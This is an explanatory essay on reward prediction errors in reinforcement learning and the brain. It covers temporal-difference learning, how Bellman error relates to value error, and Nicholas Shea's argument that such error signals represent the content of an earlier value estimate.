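# Does the reward prediction error represent how accurate an earlier value estimate was?

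## What is a reward prediction error, and what would it mean for one to be about an earlier estimate?

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner received, or now expects, and the reward it expected before. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards instead of from worked examples. Engineers build the error into game-playing programs, and many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain broadcast a similar signal. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012) that such a signal represents something about the content of another representation, the learner's earlier estimate. Judging that claim requires knowing how the error arises and what it takes for anything inside a learner to be about something.

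### How a learner stores and corrects an estimate

In the textbook set-up, an agent (an animal, a robot or a program) starts in some state and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a number and may be negative. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, makes the usual simplifying assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

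The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, which may mean giving up reward at the next step. Most formal treatments discount later rewards by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The immediate reward counts in full, the next one is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ². Jensen gives three ways to interpret γ. The agent may care less about distant rewards. The task may instead have a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending at every step, which makes later rewards less likely to arrive. Or γ may only be a device for making learning less noisy, which would fit the fact that researchers generally evaluate trained agents without discounting.

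One way for an agent to earn more reward is to learn how much reward tends to follow from each state and then head for the promising ones. Such an agent keeps a value estimate, V, for each state. The estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches the state's true value, which is the discounted reward that would follow on average from that state, given how the agent behaves. The same state can therefore have different true values if the agent behaves differently, even when the rewards stay the same. Jensen uses a small grid world in which each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, walking off a cliff gives −100 and reaching the goal gives 50. For an agent that moves at random, the squares along the cliff have low value even close to the goal, because the agent falls so often, but every square has high value for an agent that takes the best route.

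The simplest correction rule covers cases in which the reward follows at once and nothing comes after it. Suppose a rat presses a lever that usually gives ten drops of juice. The rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward that just came, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and r − V is the prediction error. With α = 0.2 and an estimate that starts at zero, three trials go like this:

| Trial | Estimate before | Reward | Error (r − V) | Estimate after |
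|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | +8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0 | −3.6 | 2.88 |

Trials 1 and 2 have the same reward but different errors because the estimate changed between them. The missing juice on trial 3 gives a negative error only because the estimate had risen above zero. If no juice had come on trial 1, the error would have been zero. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) connects this kind of rule with the Rescorla–Wagner model of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns only when it is surprised.

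Rearranging the rule gives V ← (1 − α)V + αr, a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest reward. The two forms give the same estimates on every trial, but a system that runs the averaging form never computes r − V as a separate quantity, so it has no error signal to interpret. The philosophical question therefore applies only to systems that compute the error separately, and a learning curve alone can't show whether a system does.

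### When the reward comes later

The Rescorla–Wagner model works trial by trial. As Subramanian and colleagues note, it has no account of timing within a trial, and so none of higher-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a cue that predicts only another cue. One remedy is to wait until the end of the run, add up all the reward that followed a state, and compare the sum with V. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. It computes an error at every step:

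δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then updates

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the state the agent has just left and s′ is the state it has just reached. The update moves V(s) towards the target, r + γV(s′). When no further reward can follow, V(s′) is zero and the rule reduces to the one-step version.

The target includes the estimate for the next state because the total reward from the current state on is the next reward plus the (discounted) total from the next state on. So the true value of a state equals the average next reward plus γ times the average true value of the next state. Jensen derives the TD rule from this identity by replacing the true values with the current estimates, squaring the gap between the two sides, and nudging V(s) in the direction that shrinks it. The learner does not know the averages, so it uses the one reward and next state it observed, and many small updates average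 out the noise. V(s′) stands in for all the reward that has not come yet. Using one estimate as part of the target for correcting another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a tone is followed by a light and then ten drops of juice, with α = 0.2, γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero. On the first run, the step from tone to light gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The juice then produces an error of 10, which raises V(light) to 2. On the second run, the step from tone to light gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, which raises V(tone) to 0.36 before any juice arrives on that run. Over many runs, the errors move back from the juice to the earliest cue that predicts it, while the estimates approach their true values of 10 for the light and 9 for the tone.

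The error of 1.8 comes entirely from two stored estimates, not from any reward at that moment. One estimate is part of the target that the other is compared with. "The earlier estimate" means V(s), the one the update changes.

A learner can also estimate the value of actions, as in the lever example. It then keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. In the algorithm SARSA, the target includes the estimate for the action the learner takes next, while in Q-learning it includes the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. In both, the error is the target minus the old estimate.

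### One error for estimates and for actions

A table of state values does not by itself settle what to do. The agent also has to work out where each action leads, which takes a model of the environment. The actor-critic arrangement avoids the need for a model by storing two sets of numbers. The critic holds the value estimates. The actor holds a preference, p(s, a), for each action in each state, and turns the preferences into probabilities, so that the agent more often takes the actions with higher preferences. After each step the critic computes δ, and the same δ trains both parts:

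V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βδ

where a is the action just taken and β is the actor's own learning rate. Suppose V(s) is 3, the agent goes left, gets 5, and the run ends. Then δ = 2. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the estimate rises to 3.4 and the preference for going left rises by 0.2. Had the estimate been 8, the same reward of 5 would have made going left *less* likely. The critic's estimate works as a baseline against which the actor's choices count as good or bad. Subramanian and colleagues see a likeness between such baselines and brain regions whose activity encodes the difference in value between two actions.

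The same error changes a value estimate in the critic and a tendency to act in the actor, where no value estimate changes. Anyone who takes the error to be about an estimate has to explain its role in the actor, where "that action went better than expected" seems to fit at least as well.

### Vehicles, contents and conditions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes mental representations as physical things with meaning. The physical thing, such as ink on paper, a pattern of neural firing or a voltage in a chip, is called the vehicle. The content is what the vehicle is about and how it represents that thing as being. Content sets a correctness condition, which is how things must be for the representation to be accurate. One of Shea's examples is a group of cells in the rat's hippocampus whose firing represents where the animal is. If they fire for the wrong place,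 the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. Explaining how representations can be wrong in this way is a large part of what philosophers want from a theory of content.

The rat's place signal has indicative content, which concerns how things are, whereas imperative content concerns what to do. An order to turn left has a satisfaction condition, which is met if the recipient turns left, but the order is neither accurate nor inaccurate. A single signal can have both kinds of content. Ward (2026) observes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that philosophers have written mostly about indicative content, although neuroscientists regularly ascribe content to motor commands and error signals too.

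On some theories, what a signal represents depends on its consumer, the mechanism that receives the signal and acts on it. For example, honeybees that watch a returning forager's dance fly to the nectar, and on these theories the dance has its content because of how the watching bees respond. The consumer only has to react in a regular way and doesn't need to understand the signal. In the actor-critic arrangement, δ has two consumers.

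A representation has non-conceptual content when a creature can have it without possessing the concepts a person would use to state that content. The encyclopedia article *Nonconceptual Mental Content* notes that much of the discussion focuses on conscious perception, but the notion also applies to signals the animal is never aware of. A signal in a rat's brain could therefore represent an estimate as too low, even though the rat surely lacks the concept of an estimate.

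The question presupposes that the value estimate is a representation. If V were only a setting, like the tension of a spring, it would have no content for the error to be about. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) accepts that minds carry simple non-conceptual representations of expected value, but takes them to represent a hidden quantity, "basic value", for which reward signals are only evidence. Shea makes the simpler assumption that the estimate represents the reward an action will bring on average.

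### Metarepresentation

A metarepresentation is a representation about the content of another representation. A blog post that borrows the title of Shea's paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), explains the idea with a price tag, which represents an object as having a certain price. The remark that the tag shows a higher price than it did last week is a metarepresentation because it is about the tag's content, whereas the remark that the tag is printed in red is only about its vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content. For Shea, a state is a metarepresentation if it has a correctness or satisfaction condition that concerns the content of another representation, not merely the representation itself.

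Other writers use the word more loosely or more strictly. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes representing a representation from representing it *as* a representation. Shea's test requires more than the loose sense, since the other state's content has to be part of the condition, but it does not require the learner to understand what a representation is.

Philosophers care about this question because metarepresentation has long been considered rare and sophisticated. Psychologists tie it to the ability to attribute false beliefs to others, which children show on the standard test from about the age of four. Shea says it remains highly controversial whether animals other than dolphins and some primates represent their own psychological states. If prediction errors count as metarepresentations, then rodents have metarepresentations, and perhaps insects do too.

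### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a learner stores an estimate V and computes a separate signal δ from it. The signal would be about the estimate if it had a correctness or satisfaction condition that mentioned V's content. For example, an error of +2 might be correct when V puts the reward 2 below the target, or satisfied when V goes up in proportion. On a first-order reading, the condition mentions only rewards, actions or other things in the world, not representations.

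The formula shows that the learner computes the error from an estimate, but that alone doesn't make the error about the estimate. A cashier adds up price tags to get a total, and the total is about what the customer owes, not about the tags. Similarly, when the learner bootstrapped, it computed its new estimate for the tone partly from its estimate for the light, but the tone's estimate is about juice. If being computed from an estimate were enough to make something about that estimate, every value estimate that a TD learner bootstraps would be a metarepresentation.

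A further claim is that the error *carries information about the estimate*. One thing carries information about another when its state changes the probabilities for the other, as smoke does for fire. The error meets that standard. If the reward is fixed, δ falls by one for every unit by which V rises, so a scientist who recorded both δ and r in the lever task could recover V exactly, as r − δ. She could not do so from δ alone, because an error of +2 fits both a reward of 10 against an estimate of 8 and a reward of 2 against an estimate of 0. But correlation is common, and it is not enough to make the error a representation of the estimate. Shea points out that neural representations usually correlate most strongly with other neural representations, their immediate causes and effects, so if content were determined by the strongest correlation, much of the brain would represent its own neighbouring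 parts. Correlation also doesn't explain how a signal could be mistaken, since tracking V imperfectly does not make a signal wrong about V.

The philosophical dispute is over whether the error *represents the estimate as too high or too low*. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* defends a parallel claim for predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. On this account, the error signal describes the size of the gap between an earlier prediction and the input, and it counts as a metarepresentation because it concerns the prediction's content. It is not obvious, though, what a signal must do to describe such a gap. "The reward exceeded 8 by 2" mentions no estimate, even if 8 is the number V represents, whereas "The reward exceeded what V represents by 2" does mention one. A learner that only subtracts could fit either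 description.

Suppose the lever delivers 10 units of juice every time, V is 10, and a glitch produces an error of +3. If the signal is about the estimate, it wrongly represents V as too low, and if it is about the juice, it wrongly represents the amount delivered as more than usual. Both readings predict the same behaviour, because either way V rises to 10.6 and the rat expects too much juice.

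## Does the size of the error measure how wrong the estimate was?

An error of +3 means that the earlier estimate was 3 below the target, r + γV(s′), but not necessarily 3 below the true value. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* suggests otherwise when it calls δ the error in V(s), but it also describes δ as the difference between the old estimate and a "better estimate", the target. Those descriptions agree only when the target equals the true value. The chapter explains that it usually doesn't, because the target relies on a single observed step and on V(s′), which may itself be wrong. Either problem alone can make the size of the error differ from how wrong the estimate was.

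The value error of an estimate is the true value minus the estimate. It is positive when the estimate is too low, just as δ is positive when the estimate is below the target.

### Noise

Suppose a lever gives a rat ten drops of juice half the time, at random, and nothing otherwise. The lever's true value is the average, 5. If the rat's estimate, V, is also 5, it is exactly right, yet every pull produces an error of +5 or −5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the next estimate will be 6 or 4, so the error makes the estimate worse. If V is 0, the estimate is 5 too low, but every pull that gives no juice produces an error of zero.

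*Temporal-Difference Learning* gives a more familiar example. A driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, gets stuck behind a slow truck, and takes 23. The error is 8 minutes. Moving the estimate halfway towards the outcome would add 4 minutes, which is probably too much, because the truck was probably bad luck.

Averaging helps as long as the errors keep their signs. If V stays fixed, the average error on the lever is 5 − V, which is precisely the value error. The average *size* of the errors is useless here, since it is 5 for every V from 0 to 10. (At V = 2, for example, the errors are +8 and −2.)

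### Bootstrapping

The next example has no randomness at all. State A always leads to state B and pays nothing on the way. Leaving B pays 1 and ends the run. With γ = 1, both states have a true value of 1. Here are three pairs of estimates that a learner might hold:

| V(A) | V(B) | Value error at A | δ on leaving A | δ on leaving B | Sum of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
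| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

When both estimates are zero, V(A) is wrong by 1, but the error on leaving A is 0 because the learner expects no more from B than it did from A. When V(A) is 1 and V(B) is 0, V(A) is right, but the error is −1 because V(B) is wrong. In the bottom row, the error even has the wrong sign, so the update raises V(A) when it is already too high.

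If a learner starts with V(A) = 1, which is correct, and V(B) = 0, then with α = 0.2, V(A) falls to 0.8, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.59 over the first four runs, while V(B) rises to 0.59. On the fifth run the error on leaving A is therefore exactly zero, even though V(A) is wrong by 0.41. Only after that does V(A) start to rise back towards 1. The learner computed every error and applied the update rule correctly, but the first four updates made a correct estimate worse.

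Noise and bootstrapping together can give false estimates a smaller average squared error than true ones. Suppose a tone is followed, with equal chance, either by a light and then ten drops of juice or by a buzzer and then none (again with γ = 1). The true values are 5 for the tone, 10 for the light and 0 for the buzzer. A learner with these estimates gets an error of +5 or −5 when the light or buzzer comes on and an error of 0 afterwards, so its average squared error is 12.5. If it wrongly values the light at 7.5 and the buzzer at 2.5, every error is +2.5 or −2.5, and the average squared error falls to 6.25. A learner that minimized its average squared error would therefore settle on the wrong values.

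### What the errors add up to

In the table for A and B, the sum of the errors matches the value error at A in every row. In general, if V stays fixed during a run,

G − V(s) = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the error on leaving s, δ₁ is the error one step later, and so on. G is the actual return, meaning the discounted reward that in fact followed s on that run. The identity holds because every later estimate appears twice, once with a plus sign in a target and once with a minus sign as the old estimate of the following step. Those terms cancel, leaving the rewards and −V(s). If V changes in small steps during the run, as it does in TD learning, the identity may still hold approximately.

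On leaving the office, the driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes. It is raining at the car, so the expected total rises to 40. It falls to 35 after a quick highway drive, rises to 40 behind a slow truck, and reaches 43 on the last stretch. The driver gets home after 43 minutes. If each minute counts as one unit of reward, the errors are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They add up to 13, the difference between the actual 43 minutes and the predicted 30. But the error of −5 has the wrong sign as a measure of how wrong the estimate at the car was. The driver thought 35 minutes remained, and the quick highway made that seem 5 minutes too high. In fact 38 minutes remained, so judged by what happened that day, the estimate was 3 minutes too low.

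The actual return is still only one sample. A pull of the lever is a run with a single step, so the identity gives back +5 or −5. Averaging over many runs replaces G with the true value, so the value error of V(s) equals the average discounted sum of all the errors from s onwards. The learner corrects V(s) using only the first term of that sum.

### Bellman error and value error

If V stays fixed, the average of δ over everything that can follow a state is called the state's Bellman error. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the effect of bootstrapping. When every estimate is true, the Bellman error is zero in every state. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) also gives the standard converse, that if the Bellman error is zero in every state, every estimate is true. The condition must hold in every state, since the Bellman error at A was zero when both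 estimates were zero. A tabular learner, which keeps a separate number for each state, can in principle bring the Bellman error to zero everywhere. A learner that uses fewer numbers than states may be unable to.

Engineers often use a small Bellman error as a sign that value estimates are accurate, because they can measure it without knowing the true values. Fujimoto and colleagues asked how good a sign it is. They worked with estimates for actions and subtracted in the opposite order, but with the signs used here their basic relation is

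Bellman error at s = value error at s − γ × (average value error at the next state)

Mistakes that neighbouring estimates share mostly cancel in the Bellman error. If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 1 too low, the Bellman error is only 0.01 everywhere. If each estimate is instead 1 too low or 1 too high at random, the Bellman error has an average size of 1, the same as if every estimate were 100 too low.

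Fujimoto and colleagues proved that these examples come close to the extremes. If the average size of the Bellman error is C, the average size of the value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ), with both averages weighted by how often the agent visits each state, discounted over time. This range widens as γ increases, so the Bellman error is a worse guide to the value error when horizons are long. For C = 1, the range is about 0.5 to 100 when γ = 0.99 and about 0.53 to 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0, there is no bootstrapping and the two averages are equal.

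When a learner has no experience of some relevant steps, its error can be zero on every step it has taken, however inaccurate its value estimates are. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a world with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If the learner values the first state at C and the second at C/γ, the Bellman error is zero across all its data, and this holds for any C, however large.

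#### What happened in practice

The experiments used five standard simulated bodies, including a hopper, an ant and a humanoid. The simulated physics and the policy were both deterministic, so each TD error equaled the Bellman error. Noise therefore could not explain any gap between Bellman error and value error.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained value estimates in three ways. Bellman residual minimisation directly reduces the squared gap between the old estimate and its target, by adjusting both the old estimate and the estimate inside the target. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the target fixed and moves only the old estimate towards it, so it is the closest of the three to TD learning. The Monte Carlo method fits the estimates to actual returns instead. With a million steps of experience from the policy being evaluated, Bellman residual minimisation generally gave the lowest Bellman error but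 typically the highest value error.

A smaller experiment used a single run of 1,000 steps, so that no relevant step was missing. For the body called HalfCheetah, the order reversed completely:

| Training method | Average size of Bellman error | Average size of value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 | 56.93 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 11.72 |
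| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1.00 |

The reversal did not occur for the ant, for which the Monte Carlo estimates had the lowest errors of both kinds. But across the five bodies and three methods, the ratio ran from 0.72 to 77.43, spanning most of the range the theorem allows.

The Bellman error was a worse guide to the value error when the training data came from a noisier version of the policy. At the lowest noise level, Bellman residual minimisation on the humanoid had a mean squared Bellman error of only 0.53, but its value error was 69% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a value error of only 3%, even though its mean squared Bellman error was 137.83.

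However, when Fujimoto and colleagues compared only estimates trained by the same method, and tested them on the policy's own behaviour, Bellman error and value error usually rose together, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.99 apart from one of 0.11. But when they tested the same estimates on data from the noisier policy, all five correlations for Bellman residual minimisation were negative, between −0.46 and −0.83, so smaller Bellman errors went with less accurate estimates. Bellman error can therefore indicate how inaccurate an estimate is, but the strength and even the direction of the relationship depend on how the learner was trained and which states it is now in.

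#### Why learning works anyway

TD learning can still improve estimates despite this. If a learner could replace every estimate at once with its average target, the largest value error would shrink to at most γ times its previous size. Fujimoto and colleagues use this standard result to explain the success of fitted Q-evaluation, whose estimates were often accurate even though their Bellman errors were very large. The targets need to be good enough on the whole, but a particular estimate can still get worse along the way, as V(A) did.

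Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, analysed an idealised version of TD learning with smooth, averaged updates. They proved that a weighted measure of value error falls steadily until learning stops if the environment is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent moves from any state to another as often as it moves back. They call this a very strong assumption. The walk from A to B does not satisfy it. In 100 random environments that very probably violated it, the value error still tended to fall, though not at every moment.

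All these results assume that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026) argue in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* that when history also matters, part of the TD error can persist whatever values the learner assigns to the states. A persistent error might then come from how the learner divides the world into states.

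### When the error reflects a choice

Prediction errors can be useful even when the value estimate is exactly right. In the earlier actor-critic example, the critic's estimate was 3, and the agent went left and got 5. Suppose the agent would get 1 for going right, and it goes each way half the time. Then 3 is the true value of the state, and the error is +2 whenever the agent goes left and −2 whenever it goes right. These errors average to zero, so the critic has nothing to learn from them, but the actor can use them to learn that left is better.

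Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) give the general result in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. When V is true, the expected error after an action equals the action's advantage, which is the true value of taking that action minus the true value of the state. For this agent, going left has an advantage of 2. The advantages of all the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them, add up to zero, so the state's Bellman error can be zero while the expected error after each action is not.

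If V is wrong, a single TD error is generally a biased estimate of the advantage. Schulman and colleagues point out that the discounted sum of errors over the whole run avoids this bias, however inaccurate V is, but is much noisier. They therefore blend short and long sums, giving less weight to later errors. The long sum avoids the bias because V(s) enters it only as a baseline, which can be any number that does not depend on the action the agent is about to take.

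In the left-right example, if the critic's estimate is 0, the errors are +5 and +1. The actor then raises both preferences, but left's preference still rises relative to right's by an average of 2β per choice, where β is the actor's learning rate, just as it did when the estimate was 3. A better estimate makes the actor's learning less noisy, but it isn't what makes the signal favour the better action.

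Some current methods for training language models don't use a learned value estimate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that one of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The resulting signal can't represent the accuracy of an earlier estimate, because there isn't one. *CRAFT* (2026) describes GRPO as the usual choice for training models to reason, but *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) calls a method with a learned value estimate the standard one.

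### Inaccuracy or mismatch

The error δ is the difference between the estimate and the present target, because that is what the learner computes. Even when the learner is working perfectly, δ is often not the amount by which the estimate was inaccurate. The two amounts differ on every pull of the lever that yields 0 or 10 when V = 5, and on every turn to the left or right when V = 3. Anyone who claims that the signal represents something about an earlier estimate therefore has to specify whether they mean its inaccuracy or its difference from the present target.

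*Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2005) describes TD learning as "learning a guess from a guess" and specifies a prediction by how it should relate either to data or to other predictions. A value estimate should equal the average discounted reward to come, and it should also agree with the reward and estimate that follow it. True values meet both standards, but during learning, estimates can agree with one another and still be badly wrong about the world, as V(A) and V(B) are when both are zero. Value error measures how badly an estimate fits the world, while δ compares the estimate with one particular target. The paper also describes networks in which some predictions have clear targets but no easily stated meaning in terms of the data. One can say exactly how far such a prediction is from its target but struggle to say what would make it accurate.

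Someone who prefers the inaccuracy reading could reply that δ is a noisy measurement, like a cheap thermometer that is rarely exactly right but still represents the temperature. This reply has some force for the lever, because the signed errors average out to the value error, so the signal is right on average even if it is wrong on every pull. The reply is weaker for A and B, because the error on leaving A would be the same every time the run was repeated with the same estimates, which makes δ consistently wrong about V(A). A defender would have to explain why the function of δ is to measure inaccuracy when it is consistently wrong in this way, even in a system with no fault.

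The mismatch reading avoids that problem, but it needs an explanation of why the error is about one estimate in particular. When V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0, the error of −1 on leaving A reflects a disagreement between the two estimates, and V(B) is the mistaken one. The formula alone gives no reason to say that the error is about V(A). The reason to single out V(A) is that the learner then changes it and not V(B). That reason doesn't apply in Bellman residual minimisation, where the learner changes both.

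The choice of reading also affects what counts as misrepresentation. On the mismatch reading, the signal is wrong only if something disturbs the computation, like the glitch that produced an error of +3 when the juice was exactly as predicted. On the inaccuracy reading, an unlucky pull or a bad estimate elsewhere is enough to make it wrong. If a rat has learned that the lever pays off half the time, and its dopamine neurons fire strongly when the juice comes, the neurons are misrepresenting an accurate estimate on the inaccuracy reading but not on the mismatch reading.

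## Why does Nicholas Shea hold that the signal represents what another representation says?

Shea holds that a reward prediction error represents that an earlier value estimate differs from the reward just received, and by how much. Because the signal represents this difference, an unlucky pull of a lever does not make it wrong. He argues for this view using a model of a learner with so few internal states that one can ask what each one represents.

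### A learner with two levers

The learner chooses among several acts. It stores an estimate of each act's payoff and chooses each act with probability proportional to its estimate. The payoff follows at once, and the learner corrects its estimate for the chosen act by the one-step rule, adding αδ, and leaves its other estimates unchanged.

Suppose a rat has two levers. The left one always gives 8 drops of juice and the right one always gives 2. The rat's estimates for both levers start at 2, so it presses each half the time. Its first press on the left produces an error of +6. With α = 0.2, the estimate for the left lever rises to 3.2, and the rat now chooses left about 62% of the time. Two more presses on the left raise the estimate to 4.93 and the share of left presses to 71%. In the long run, the left estimate approaches 8 while the right stays at 2, and the rat presses left 80% of the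 time. Its average reward rises from 5 drops per press to 6.8.

A rat that always pressed the left lever would get 8 drops, but a rat that chooses in proportion to its estimates keeps trying both levers, so it can update its estimates if the right lever improves. The size of each estimate also affects how often it presses each lever, whereas a rat that always pressed the lever with the higher estimate would make the same choices with estimates of 3 and 2 as with estimates of 8 and 2.

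This model leaves out two complications. No reward comes later, so there is no bootstrapping and the target is just the payoff. The same stored number is also used both to predict the payoff and to guide the choice. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes Shea's account as based on the actor-critic framework, where δ also trains a separate set of preferences. This model has no such preferences, so δ changes only an estimate.

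### What each state represents

Shea takes the estimate for an act to represent the reward that the act will bring on average. The average is a better candidate than the next payoff because it makes the estimate about right, which helps to explain why a rat that relies on the estimate chooses well. For the lever that gives ten drops half the time and none otherwise, a rat's estimate ends up near five drops. No pull ever gives five drops, so the estimate would be wrong every time if it represented the next payoff.

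The feedback signal represents the reward that has just come. To subtract its estimate from that reward, the rat needs an internal representation of the amount of juice. Both the estimate and the feedback signal are first-order representations, since they concern levers and juice.

Shea then gives the error two contents. Its indicative content is that the content of the estimate for the act differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. Its imperative content is that the learner should revise the estimate up or down in proportion to that difference. After the rat's first press on the left lever, the error of +6 represents the estimate for that lever as 6 below the feedback, and its imperative content is that the learner should raise the estimate by a share of that gap.

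States with both indicative and imperative content are called pushmi-pullyu representations. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) introduces the two kinds of content with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the bag is wrong in the first case and the list is wrong in the second. A pushmi-pullyu representation works in both ways at once. The indicative half of the error's content can be false while the imperative half is satisfied. This happens if a glitch produces an error of +3 when the estimate equals the payoff, and the estimate then rises by 0.6. If the error is correct but the estimate fails to change, the indicative half is true but the imperative half is not satisfied.

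The imperative half specifies a revision "in proportion" because closing the whole gap would usually be a mistake. With α = 1, the estimate would equal the last payoff. On the lever that gives ten drops half the time, it would keep jumping between 0 and 10, always 5 away from the true value. With α = 0.2, its typical distance from the true value in the long run is about 1.7 (the square root of 25α/(2 − α)). However, a smaller α slows learning. After n presses of a lever, the average gap between the estimate and the true value is (1 − α)ⁿ of its original size, so with α = 0.2 about 11% remains after ten presses.

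#### Which estimate, and which feedback?

In the model, an error of +6 concerns the lever the rat has just pressed, because the learner changes only the estimate for that act. The number itself doesn't specify the lever, so the content is something like "*this* estimate is 6 too low to match the feedback", where the context determines which estimate "this" refers to. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea leaves open whether simple representations pick things out in this context-dependent way, so this detail is not part of his thesis.

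The phrase "current feedback" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what the feedback signal represents or the juice itself. Suppose the rat's estimate is 6 and it gets 10 drops, but its taste receptors overreact and the feedback signal represents 12. The prediction error is then +6, which is correct on the first reading but wrong on the second, because the estimate was only 4 drops too low. The blog post on Shea's paper describes the error as concerning a relation between the contents of two representations, which fits the first reading. Shea's conclusion follows on either reading, because the content of the estimate is part of the condition in both.

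The phrase fits temporal-difference learning even less well. The error of 1.8 on the step from tone to light came before any juice, so only the learner's estimate for the light could count as feedback. To cover this case, the indicative content has to be that the old estimate differs from the target, which is itself partly an estimate. The error still changes only the old estimate, so that part of Shea's argument still applies.

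### The test for metarepresentation

Shea calls his criterion "a reasonably stringent test" because a state's correctness or satisfaction condition has to concern the content of another representation, not just the representation itself. For example, a signal might track the energy use of the neurons that carry the rat's estimate, so that the body can adjust their blood supply. That signal might represent something about those neurons, but it would fail the test because its correctness doesn't depend on how much juice they represent.

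Shea offers the test as a sufficient condition, so he doesn't have to say what all metarepresentations have in common. Either a correctness condition or a satisfaction condition is enough to pass it. Shea attributes both to the prediction error, so a critic has to reject both.

The imperative half is open to doubt. Ward argues that a state that shapes what a system does is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Otherwise it is a mere trigger. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, for example, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but on her view it does not represent a command to contract. The error in Shea's model looks like a trigger by this standard, because it always acts on the estimate by the same rule. Someone who accepts Ward's standard could still accept Shea's conclusion because of the indicative half, which this objection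 does not affect.

### The argument in steps

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. The estimate for an act represents the reward that the act brings on average, and the feedback signal represents the reward that has just come.
2. The error carries information about the difference between them.
3. The learner uses the error to move the estimate up or down in proportion.
4. The learner comes to choose well because the error carries this information and the learner uses it in this way.
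5. When a signal's information and its use together explain a system's success like this, the signal represents the condition it carries information about and directs the change it produces.
6. So the error represents the content of the estimate as differing from the current feedback by a certain amount, and directs the learner to revise the estimate in proportion.
7. A state is a metarepresentation if its correctness or satisfaction condition concerns the content of another representation.
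8. So the error is a metarepresentation.

The premise about information is the easiest to defend. As long as the learner subtracts correctly, the error matches the difference perfectly, although the error alone is not enough to work out the estimate. This is a reason to think the error represents a relation and not the estimate's absolute level.

The premise about use is true of the model by construction. The argument relies heavily on it, because comparing two representations need not produce a representation of either. Suppose a device subtracts the reading of an indoor thermometer from that of an outdoor one and opens a window when the result is negative. A negative result is most naturally read as meaning that it is cooler outside, which is a fact about the air. The device doesn't change either thermometer, whereas Shea's learner changes the value estimate, one of the two things it compared,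 and it is hard to describe what that change is for without mentioning the estimate.

The premise that links explanation to content comes from Shea's general theory of representation. In it, he looks for the conditions that explain why a system's useful outcomes became established, for instance through learning or natural selection. Information alone is too weak to fix content, as the earlier point about correlation showed, but use alone is also unsatisfactory. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared explaining success by content fixed by use alone to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep. Shea replies that such explanations are not empty, but they become more substantial if the signal must also carry information about the relevant condition.

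#### The premise that carries the weight

Shea's argument depends most on the fourth step, because he needs the *content* of the estimate to help explain the learner's success. If success depended only on the firing rate of the neurons that carry the estimate, the error signal could be about that firing rate, and it would fail Shea's test just as the signal about energy use did.

Two rats could learn equally well even if expecting more juice made the neurons that carry the estimate fire faster in one rat and more slowly in the other. An error of +6 would then have to make these neurons fire faster in the first rat and more slowly in the second, so a rule stated only in terms of firing rates would have to be different for each rat. A single rule stated in terms of content covers both: when the estimate represents less juice than came, it is changed to represent more. This rule also explains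 why the change helps, since the rats choose levers by how much juice their estimates represent.

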